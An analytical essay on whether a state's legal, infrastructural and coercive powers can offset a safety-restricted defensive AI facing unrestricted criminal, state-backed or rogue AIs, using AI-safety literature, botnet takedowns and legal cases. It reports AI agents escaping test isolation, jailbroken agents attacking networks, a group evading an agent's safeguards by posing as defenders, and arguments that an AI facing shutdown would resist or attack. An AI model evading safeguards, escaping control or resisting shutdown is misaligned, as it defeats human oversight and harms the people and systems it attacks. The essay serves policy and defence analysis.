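# Can control of law, infrastructure and physical force make up for a restricted AI?

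## What a state controls besides computers

A government can try to stop a hostile AI system by using a better AI of its own or by taking away the servers, chips, electricity, money and network connection the system depends on. The second approach matters most to a government that restricts its own AI for safety, because the hostile AI may have no restrictions.

Suppose a government agency runs an AI that watches the country's networks for intrusions. The AI may propose any step, such as isolating a machine or blocking an address, but an official has to approve each one, which takes ten minutes. The opposing AI needs no approval and acts every ten seconds, so it makes sixty moves for each of the defender's. It runs on four rented servers: two in the agency's own country, one in an allied country, and one in a country whose government ignores the agency's requests. The agency loses if it relies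 only on its AI. But it can also get a court order requiring the hosting company at home to close the opponent's account, which shuts down two of the four servers no matter how fast the opposing AI acts.

The agency uses a restricted AI, meaning one that its developer or operator limits for safety, for example by refusals, human approval of actions, or a duty to obey the law. It faces an unrestricted AI, which has no such limits. The difference in ability between the two systems is the capability gap. Restrictions widen this gap to the agency's disadvantage, and the argument here is that a state can make up the loss by other means.

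### Three kinds of opponent

Criminals already run AI without restrictions. In November 2026 the security company Malbear Labs described an operator who had used an AI agent (a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself) to attack a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that the provider hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that the agent worked for more than two weeks, that the operator had overridden the model's safeguards, and that the transcripts contained no refusals. The operator checked in occasionally to type "Go on" or "Stop". Malbear did not link the activity to a state.

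Some strong models are also open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes tested one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed the intrusion in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed it in six or seven of ten. A criminal with an open-weight model like this has a weaker tool than the best closed models, but the developer can no longer withdraw it.

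A hostile state can use the same tools and has resources that no gang has. In 2025 a group that the American developer Anthropic identified as sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty targets. The group got round the agent's restrictions by claiming to be doing defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The group was renting the AI, so Anthropic could end the service. No company could do that to a state that runs models in its own data centres, on its own grid and under the protection of its own police.

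A rogue AI is an unrestricted AI that no person or organisation controls. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes it as a possible new class of threat actor that defence planners overlook because they think about states and human groups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how such a system could copy itself into scattered data centres and fund itself by stealing, much as North Korea has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft.

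These are scenarios, and the nearest recorded event came in July 2026, when agents in an internal test at OpenAI got past the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to share models. Woodward and Rogoyski think "rogue" is the wrong word for it, since people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Their objection has some merit, because OpenAI ran the environment the agents came from and could close it. A true rogue AI would have no operator for a state to contact. It would also have no territory or legal standing, and would have to rent, deceive or steal to get everything it used. In principle, that makes it more vulnerable than any other opponent to being denied resources, though nobody could serve a legal order on it.

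### Owning computers and deciding who may have them

A state can decide who uses a technology it doesn't own, while owning a great deal of computing power does not in itself give it control over anyone else's. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. The department owned neither the models nor the machines they ran on. Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two did not return until 1 July.

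The argument here depends on a state's power to decide who else may have computing power, chips, money or a network connection. A lever is a means by which a state can deny an opponent something it needs. States usually use levers through an intermediary, a company between a user and a service, such as a bank, a cloud provider or a domain registry. The June letter worked so fast because its recipient obeys American law, so it is good evidence about control over intermediaries but no evidence about opponents who can do without them.

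Large AI systems do depend on physical infrastructure, which makes them easier to deny to an opponent. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats infrastructure as the main constraint on AI, because training clusters can draw hundreds of megawatts and where computing can be moved depends on power, cooling and connection speed. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. That concentration helps either country against most opponents, but much less against the other.

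### How a chokepoint works

The theory behind such levers is older than the AI systems in question. A chokepoint is a place in a network or supply chain that many users must pass through and few parties control. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, attribute the many chokepoints in the world economy to the uneven growth of networks. A newcomer gains most by connecting where many others already connect, so a few nodes become hubs with most of the links, and no single user can then easily leave. Businesses build these hubs to save money, and governments later discover that they can use them as levers. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

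According to Farrell and Newman, a state with authority over a hub can see what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can deny others passage, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks and by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorist finance. SWIFT found it hard to refuse, partly because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, forbade SWIFT to serve listed Iranian banks, and the country's main financial institutions lost their connection to the international payment system. Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a top priority in the nuclear talks.

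Both effects matter for the agency in the example. It learns where the opponent is by seeing what passes through a hosting company or a bank, and it stops the opponent by denying passage.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can do either only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it, so having the hub on its soil is not enough. American agencies collected enormous amounts of internet traffic because so much of it crossed the United States, but in 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the US government had largely refrained from cutting others off. It lacked the legal tools to make technology companies do so, and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. The June 2026 letter suggests that this reluctance has weakened, at least for advanced AI models.

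### The argument in five conditions

Put in full, the case for relying on these advantages has five conditions and a conclusion:

1. The opponent depends on physical and commercial inputs, such as servers, money, chips and power.
2. Few parties supply them.
3. The state can reach those parties, by law or by force.
4. The state finds the opponent in time.
5. The state can bear the cost of cutting the supply.

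Therefore the state can win with a weaker AI.

The argument is attractive because none of the conditions in the list is about how good the defender's AI is. A hosting company can close a customer's account without outthinking the customer. But if any one of the conditions fails, the contest with the four servers has a different outcome.

An opponent may not need to rent any computers. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a criminal agent that the security company Symantec observed through a decoy system in the summer of 2026. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and it drew its computing from the systems it broke into, at the victims' expense. The agency could close every rental account in the country without affecting such an agent. The agent still needs hardware and electricity, but it has no customer relationship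 through which a state could act.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects this to grow. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* cites his September 2026 warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could control the entire internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's forecast, but it concerns the condition that the other four depend on.

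If the opponent rents servers in a market with hundreds of sellers, the agency may have two accounts closed on Monday, only for the opponent to open two more with other firms on Tuesday. This is displacement, the movement of blocked activity to another supplier or country. Farrell and Newman cite the oil market as one with too many sellers for any single point of control. Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, thinks such control requires a near monopoly and that market leadership is not enough. By his figures, the dollar meets this standard, with a part in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, and so does the chip designer Nvidia, with more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips. How easily the opponent can find other servers depends on the model it uses. A model that needs racks of the best chips can run in few places, while a small one can run on ordinary rented machines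 almost anywhere.

The fourth server in the example is outside the judge's jurisdiction. Because an AI is software, a copy on that server can start again elsewhere if the agency and its ally shut down the other three. The limits of jurisdiction may therefore matter more against an AI than against an opponent made up of people and buildings. Even the SWIFT measures of 2012 required both American pressure and European law.

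A state may also be unable to shut down an AI at home, even with the police, power lines and data centres on its territory, if no law lets it use them for that purpose. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States can currently cut power quickly and lawfully to an AI that has escaped its deployer's control. A bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

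Slow detection looks like the defender's biggest weakness in the recorded cases. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on the 16th, but OpenAI did not detect unusual activity until the 19th, even though the agents were its own. Malbear found the telecommunications attack during a routine sweep for exposed directories, because the operator had left the working files unprotected. Not every attacker will be this careless. If the opposing AI in the example needs one night to copy a ministry's files, an order to close an account that the judge signs on the third day comes too late to protect them.

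Finally, the harm an action would do to others can stop a state that has everything else it needs. Suppose the two domestic servers share a data centre with a hospital's records, and the agency can be sure of stopping the opponent only by closing the whole site. The June 2026 letter did similar damage when businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning. Over time, using a chokepoint also often gives everyone who depends on it, including allies, a reason to build an alternative. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS navigation signal in a crisis, and, as Woodward and Rogoyski recall, the mere possibility led Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS. Farrell and Newman expected states to respond in the same way to chokepoints in financial and information networks.

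The argument needs all five conditions at once, so modest doubts about each add up. If each condition held with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, all five would hold with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Having several levers improves the odds, since the state needs only one of them to work. With three independent levers, each with a 0.33 chance of working, the probability that at least one works would be 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or about 0.70. But the levers cannot be fully independent, because a state that has not found the opponent can use none of them. If finding the opponent is treated as one shared condition, the probability falls to 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)³], or about 0.64, and adding more levers cannot raise it above 0.8. These inputs are only illustrative, but whatever their values, the chance of success cannot exceed the chance of finding the opponent.

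A more able AI will probably find new suppliers faster and stay hidden longer, so the capability gap that a state's other powers are meant to offset also weakens those powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an extreme case in which an AI takes over robots, gains a physical foothold and rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. Such a system would no longer depend on anything a state could withhold. Colgan and colleagues expect officials to want a power cut most in a milder case, when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. The argument that state control can make up for a restricted AI is also most plausible in that case, where the opposing AI can outpace the restricted defender but still needs things that other people own.

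## What safety restrictions cost a defending AI

A restricted AI can lose to an unrestricted one even when its owner has far more computers, because its rules forbid some of the moves that win. The more the contest depends on those moves, the greater the disadvantage. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an optimistic starting point in 2019, and much of the later disagreement is about where it fails.

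### Copying the opponent

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people do not want it to have, controls the other 1 per cent. He argues that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources should end up serving human purposes if humans can match whatever the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. Stealing a strategy just means copying it. If an unaligned AI makes money in some way, an AI that works for people can make money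 in the same way and pay it into a different account.

The 99 per cent comes from a proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and the rules divide a total of 1 among the players. The games are symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected total, whatever the unknown facts about the world are. With k = 100, the majority divides itself into 99 groups, each as large as the minority. Each group picks its actions independently, with the same probabilities the minority uses. Since nothing in the game distinguishes the hundred groups, each can expect 1 per cent of the total, so the majority can expect 99 per cent.

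The 99 groups don't have to coordinate, which helps because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But the majority has to know the minority's strategy and be able to copy it. Taylor regards this as a major problem because the best action depends on a player's situation. For example, a hospital gains nothing from copying how an intruder hides in its network.

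A safety restriction also breaks the symmetry. If the opponent breaks into strangers' machines to get computing power and the defender's AI may not, the 99 groups can't copy the opponent and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, though they may still win. Suppose each side's influence were proportional to the number of moves it made, and the majority had 99 machines that each waited ten minutes for approval before every move, while the opponent had one machine that acted every ten seconds. In ten minutes the majority would make 99 moves and the opponent 60, so the majority's share of influence would fall from 99 per cent to about 62. A big enough lead in resources can outweigh a heavy restriction, but in this example the restriction removes most of the lead.

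### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build capable AI without learning to give it the goals they want. Building a very capable AI would then be a good strategy only for someone willing to accept whatever goals it had. A government that keeps its strongest model switched off because it can't yet trust the model faces a mild version of this problem.

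Another way Christiano says the assumption can fail fits the restricted defender almost exactly. People care about many things besides influence over the future. If an AI with 1 per cent of resources spends all of it on gaining influence, and humans spend a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI may end up with nearly 10 per cent of the influence. People may also have scruples about how they gain resources, and a duty to obey the law works like a scruple. Christiano expects such preferences to matter little in most cases, but he accepts that strong ones probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them.

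People are also easier to threaten than software. An AI that doesn't care about human life could threaten to release an engineered plague, and its opponents would have no equivalent threat. It could demand half of everything in exchange for not destroying the world, a threat that a majority who want the world to survive can't make. Christiano notes that machines might instead be more vulnerable than people, because their reliance on complex infrastructure could be a greater liability than human dependence on ecosystems. A state that hopes to win by cutting off servers and electricity is counting on this being true.

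If an AI needs a certain official's approval and does whatever that official wants, an opponent can defeat it by persuading the official. The official could refuse all outside contact, but few people would accept that, and an official who did would know less about what to approve. Wei Dai, in a comment on Christiano's post, argues that there is a basic tension between deferring to people and competing well. He argues that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, especially against an opponent that exploits the mistakes, and that people cannot copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind, such as making money while keeping the owner in control. Broad instructions slow the AI less than approval of every step does, but they also leave the official with less to check.

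Christiano thinks the assumption is not really true but is close enough to act on. Readers of the post were more doubtful. Twenty-three of them estimated the probability that he was right about this, with answers from 5 to 75 per cent and a median of 28. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll shows little more than that people who had thought about the question disagreed.

Near the end of the post, Christiano points out that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's harmful strategy, since it can stop the minority from carrying it out. For a state, this matters more than the post's verdict. An agency does this when it has a hosting account closed. But the remark assumes that the majority can act together. Rohin Shah, another commenter, agreed that humans who held 99 per cent of resources, had solved alignment and were not fighting each other would probably keep their share, but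 he was unsure how the world would get there. A large state facing a criminal gang is already close to that position, but when it faces a rival of similar size, there is no majority that can stop the rival.

### Why a good AI may fail to stop a bad one

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is much less hopeful. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, which would be more powerful than the agents that criminals ran in 2026. He argues that in many scenarios powerful good AGIs would fail to defend against bad ones, because attackers have an advantage, people do not trust the good AGIs enough, resources are limited, and the defenders may need to prevent bad AGIs from being created.

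Attack may be easier than defence because, as *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* explains, a defender has to secure many weaknesses and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a ministry's network has 100 weaknesses and its AI closes each with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it closes them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so an attacker who can find any remaining weakness gets in about 63 per cent of the time. If the AI's probability of closing each weakness is 0.999, the attacker's chance falls to about 10 per cent. A small loss of ability can therefore make a breach much more likely. But a defender with a better model can close weaknesses before any attack begins.

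The lack of trust is harder to fix with a better model, because a more able AI could do more damage with the access it is given. An AI that defends a whole network needs access to all of it, and officials who cannot verify its goals have good reason to refuse. An attacker's AI doesn't need anyone's permission. It can steal money and computing power, lie to the people who guard a system, and destroy things that the defender has to keep running. If the defending AI did the same, its owners would lose much of what they wanted to protect and would trust it even less.

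Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks the only feasible options may be extreme ones, such as using force to stop anyone from creating AGI, or relying for defence on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction. He also thinks such measures are unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGIs aggressively.

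Byrnes and Christiano agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that a defender may have to stop an opponent it cannot match, and using force to prevent the creation of AGI would be a clear exercise of state power. They disagree about whether copying an opponent's strategy usually works well enough to make this unnecessary. The problems Byrnes raises about trust and aggressive use would also slow a government that had all the power it needed, if it relied on an AI to tell it where to strike.

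### Restrictions on thinking and on acting

Safety measures can restrict an AI's thinking or its actions, and the law can do much more about one kind of restriction than the other. A restriction on thinking makes the system slower or less able to work things out. Developers impose one when they offer a smaller model, allow less time for reasoning, or hold back their strongest system. A restriction on acting leaves the AI's abilities intact but limits their use, for example by banning intrusion and deception or by making the AI wait for approval.

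Legal authority can remove restrictions on what an authorised defender's AI may do, but it can't make the AI faster or more capable. If the agency's minister signs a standing order that lets its AI isolate infected machines without asking, the ten-minute wait disappears. But if the agency has a small model that needs thirty seconds to work out each step, and the opponent needs ten, the opponent still makes three moves for every one of the agency's. If the agency's model cannot recognise the infection at all, the order doesn't help. A state can buy a better model, if one exists, or more computing power, but that takes money and time.

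Whether permission alone can lift a refusal depends on where the developer built it in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes refusals trained into the model itself, separate classifiers that screen for misuse, and detection of abuse after it happens. A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer in an afternoon, but generally has to retrain the model to remove a trained refusal.

### What vetted defenders received in 2026

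In 2026, developers gave selected defenders versions of their models with fewer cyber safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Refusals hurt defenders because much of their work resembles an attack. In Anthropic's testing, its Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A defender whose AI refuses to write the same exploit will find it harder to tell which unpatched machines an attacker could break into that quickly.

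In August OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the classifiers that screen ordinary users' requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further for security work and to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each model would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

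Nearly all of the difference on these requests therefore came from retraining the model rather than from removing the outer safeguards. The test is OpenAI's own, and it consists of requests that a general model is especially likely to refuse. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Still, the result matters for a state that expects to lift its AI's restrictions by law in an emergency. An agency with a court's permission to enter an opponent's server may find that its model still refuses to help, unless a developer has already trained one that will.

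The same release also shows that a model's willingness has little to do with its ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did best on a harder exploit test within the standard limit of 300 turns. The Cyber version also did worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. OpenAI placed both models in the same band of cyber capability. The extra training also had a specialist purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of willingness, but raising the share of requests the model complied with from 2 per cent to 95 did not make it better on every test.

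In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. It used the same arrangement for version 5.1 in September (Anthropic, 2026). Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applies the safeguards as a layer of settings when the model runs, separate from the model's parameters. If so, a vetted defender regains access to abilities the model already had as soon as Anthropic changes the settings.

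For everyone else, Anthropic's safeguards can limit how well the AI reasons as well as what it does. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that Fable 5 can block a question about cybersecurity and pass it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that may still answer it. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions across all users, but a security team that asks about intrusions all day would presumably trigger it far more often.

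Even vetted defenders still face some restrictions. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and limits what they may use the models for, because it accepts that reduced safeguards carry extra risks from both misuse and misalignment. It also encourages them to use an automatic review that examines an agent's riskier actions before they run and can block destructive ones. If the agency replaced its official with a check of this kind for routine steps, it could recover much of the ten minutes without letting its AI act unchecked, but it would have to trust the automatic reviewer.

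In these programmes the developer decided who counted as a defender. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first offered Mythos, began in April with about 50 partners, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a planned expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. By September, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to certain organisations in the United States. OpenAI kept the full cyber abilities of its stronger model, Astra, for a small group of testers that Fortune (2026) says included the US government and operators of critical infrastructure. An allied government's agency could have every power it needed under its own law, including wider powers than any private defender has, and still have access only to the public version.

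## Legal authority and its limits

A court order can give an agency legal powers that no AI model can. It can force a company to open its records or cut off a customer, and it can authorize police to break into a stranger's router. It can also lift legal restrictions on what the agency's own AI may do.

The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes the court orders that American prosecutors have used against botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. In 2023 they obtained a warrant for customer records about the servers behind the Qakbot botnet. Other orders let investigators identify a botnet's victims by recording which addresses connect to it, but don't let them record the content of the messages. In 2014 a court ordered several domain registries to block the names that controlled the Gameover Zeus botnet and to redirect its traffic to a substitute server.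 Private companies can also go to court, and in 2020 Microsoft won an injunction against the Trickbot botnet.

Entering the hijacked machines themselves was harder before 2016, because an American federal judge could normally authorise a search only within the judge's own district. The Justice Department argued that a large botnet might require action in all 94 districts, and that coordinating 94 warrants was impossible in practice. A change to the rules of criminal procedure, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), now lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches across the country if the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers in at least five districts.

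### The KV botnet warrant

The FBI used this rule against the KV botnet, which consisted of hundreds of American home and small-office routers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, sent its traffic through them so that its attacks on American infrastructure seemed to come from inside the United States. The routers' owners were innocent and usually did not know that anything was wrong.

The United States and four allies published a warning about the group on 24 May 2023. The FBI then used industry tips, victim reports and data from the botnet to identify infected routers in more than five districts.

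An FBI agent in Houston argued in the *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, sworn by telephone on 6 December, that the malware was evidence of a crime and that the hackers had used the routers to commit it. The owners' innocence did not bar the search, because the Supreme Court had already allowed searches of property belonging to people not suspected of a crime. The magistrate judge found probable cause.

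The FBI planned to send out a command that the botnet itself used. Only infected routers could respond, and their replies would give the FBI their addresses. Agents would then delete the malware with its own self-delete command and change the routers' settings to make reinfection harder. The FBI had tested the deletion on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet. In its warrant application, the FBI asked for permission to repeat these steps at any hour for 14 days, but not to read the owners' files or take their hardware.

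The FBI also asked to delay telling the owners for up to 60 days, because early publicity could have led the hackers to destroy evidence or alter the malware. It planned to post a public notice afterwards and ask internet providers to inform their customers. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* made the operation public on 31 January 2024. Owners could undo the FBI's changes by restarting their routers, but a restart left the routers open to reinfection.

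A warrant can authorise deception as well as intrusion. The Kelihos botnet had no central server to seize, so the FBI obtained a warrant to feed the infected machines false routing information, which made them connect only to a server the FBI controlled.

The KV case is good evidence that a state can act lawfully and on a large scale on machines it doesn't own. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* describes a similar operation, which the hackers tried and failed to stop, against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices. But the KV case gives little reason to think the law can keep up with an AI. More than six months passed between the public warning and the warrant, although finding the routers and testing the commands probably took most of that time. The plan also depended on the malware continuing to respond to the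 same commands. An AI that could rewrite its own software overnight might make the tests useless before a judge saw the results.

### How a government could abuse such warrants

In *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, Edgar (2024) praises the KV operation but finds its legal theory frightening. Search warrants are meant for investigating crimes, but this one authorized a clean-up operation, and the hackers were very unlikely ever to face trial. One judge approved action nationwide after hearing only the government's side, on a standard of proof lower than "more likely than not". Edgar fears that a government could use the same theory to delete any code it called criminal, such as file-sharing programs, or encrypted messaging if Congress outlawed it.

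He wants Congress to replace these warrants with a specific law. It would cover only devices hijacked from innocent owners, and would forbid the government to interfere with their normal functions or copy other data. Courts could get independent technical advice, and the government would have to audit each operation and report back. The FBI accepted several of these limits in the KV case, but its affidavit doesn't bind the next agency that asks for a warrant.

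AI would make such a law harder to write. The KV malware had no legitimate users, but thousands of companies may run the same open-weight model as a criminal. If a warrant described only the model's files, a command to delete them would also delete the companies' copies. The warrant would have to describe something that only the hostile copies did, such as contacting a particular control server, and a capable AI would try to avoid any behavior that set those copies apart.

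### Five legal forms for a defensive AI

A defensive AI has to obey laws that an attacker can ignore, because the people or organisation behind it would be liable if it broke them. But its operator may have lawful access to money, staff, communication channels and the help of the authorities, and the public is more likely to believe its warnings. What the AI is legally allowed to do depends on which of five main kinds of body it works for.

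| Legal form | What the AI may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its own and its clients' systems against clear attackers | Has few lawful options on other people's servers |
| Police | Use powers that private companies lack against an AI that breaks the law | Must wait for an offence and stay within the state's territory |
| Army | Act against foreign opponents, whatever their own country's law says | Must obey the law of war, cannot normally act against the state's own citizens, and may provoke a war |
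| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad, possibly outside local law | Risks escalation if anyone discovers the operation |
| Sovereign | Take any action that the constitution allows, having taken over the functions of a state or become its leader's close adviser | May need a democratic mandate of its own if it does not answer to political leaders |

In the example of the four servers, a security company could defend the ministry's network but would need the hosting firms' consent or a court order to act against the servers. The police could seize the two at home and ask the ally to deal with the one on its territory. The fourth would fall to the army or a security service, and breaking into it could count as an act of war.

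A rogue AI within a country's borders would normally be a police matter, but the police need an offence to act on. If an AI gained power entirely by lawful persuasion, they would have no grounds to stop it. The owner's consent can sometimes make an offence unnecessary. A developer that discovers its own agents misbehaving can switch them off without a warrant. But an owner may not believe that its AI is dangerous, or may want it to take power, and then the state has to wait until the AI breaks the law.

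A legislature could give a defensive AI wider powers, but safety would then depend more on the AI doing what its operators want and on the operators using it properly. The public would also probably object more strongly to illegal acts by a powerful AI than by a weak one, so legal limits may be hardest to relax for the AIs that could make the most use of wider powers. A sovereign AI would escape most of these limits, but creating one would mean handing the government to one AI to prevent a takeover by another.

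### Software without an owner

Economic sanctions normally forbid people to deal with someone's property. A court case about Tornado Cash tested whether sanctions can apply to software that has no owner. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. The programs pool cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't easily link a withdrawal to the person who made the deposit.

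North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money, and the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. The Treasury relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

By then the developers had given up control of the programs that pooled the money. In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, they had made at least twenty programs immutable, so nobody could change or remove them. Six users sued the Treasury, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024).

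Willett reasoned that property can be owned and that an owner can usually keep others out, but nobody could keep anyone out of these programs. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine that offers a contract to whoever puts in a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, while with immutable code there is no other party to make a contract with. He also rejected the argument that the code was a service, since he saw it as a tool that ran without human effort. The programs kept running despite the sanctions, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. Willett acknowledged the danger but left it to Congress to change the law.

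The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the users wanted to continue the case because the Treasury had not ruled out sanctioning the service again. The developers could still be prosecuted. Dutch authorities arrested one of them, and an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, on a money-transmitting charge in 2025. The jury did not reach a verdict on the money-laundering and sanctions charges, and The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Storm was still seeking an acquittal.

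The ruling may apply only narrowly. In *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the law firm BCLP expects a different result where an organisation keeps some control over its software or can exclude users. An AI on four rented servers also looks more like Willett's vending machine than like immutable code, because each server has an owner who can unplug it. The AI's lack of an owner should therefore be a bigger problem for sanctions, which restrict what people may deal with, than for a warrant, which lets officials act on a machine.

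A warrant could still be hard to get if an AI escaped without anyone intending it. The FBI's nationwide warrant in the KV case depended on an investigation into a crime, which is committed by "whoever" knowingly transmits harmful code and intentionally causes damage. In that case, the offenders were Chinese hackers. With an unintended escape, prosecutors would have to find a person whose conduct fitted the offence, or persuade a judge that the AI itself could commit it. The emergency sanctions law covers only threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, which might exclude an AI that escaped from a laboratory in California.

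### What it would take to deter an AI

The law also works by making people afraid to break it. Storm's conviction may discourage other programmers, and a company that ignores a court order risks fines and losing its business. These threats help explain why a state can act through intermediaries.

The threat of punishment may not deter an AI that has nothing to lose. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) considers a future AI that can outperform people at most tasks and has goals that conflict with theirs. The AI already expects people to switch it off or reprogram it when they can, which would defeat its goals completely, so a threat to punish it for harming people gives it no further reason to behave. People in turn have more reason to strike early because they expect the AI to resist. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to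 attack, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI values reaching its goal at 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of getting there by attacking people. Attacking is then worth 10 to it, while obeying, which ends in shutdown, is worth 0. Punishment fails to deter the AI because no fine can make a failed attack worse than shutdown. If an obedient AI could earn and keep computing power that it valued at 30, it would do better to obey, and the threat of confiscating that computing power could deter an attack. But if the AI later had a 40 per cent chance of winning, attacking would be worth 40 and the deterrent would fail.

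Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring basic claims for harm done to them. They don't think a right not to be switched off would be enough, because people could not credibly promise to honour it. Ordinary trade leaves both sides better off, and each deal is small enough for a court to enforce. An AI with wealth and continuing trade would have something the law could take away.

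Proponents of giving AIs these rights accept that the rights might help AIs gain power faster, but think this less likely than it first appears. The objection is serious for a state that hopes to win by withholding resources, because the state would be giving a possible opponent a lawful way to buy them. Confiscation also works only on property the state can find and seize. In the criminal cases of 2026, however, the AI usually had a human operator, whom the state could still threaten with ordinary legal penalties.

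### Emergency powers in late 2026

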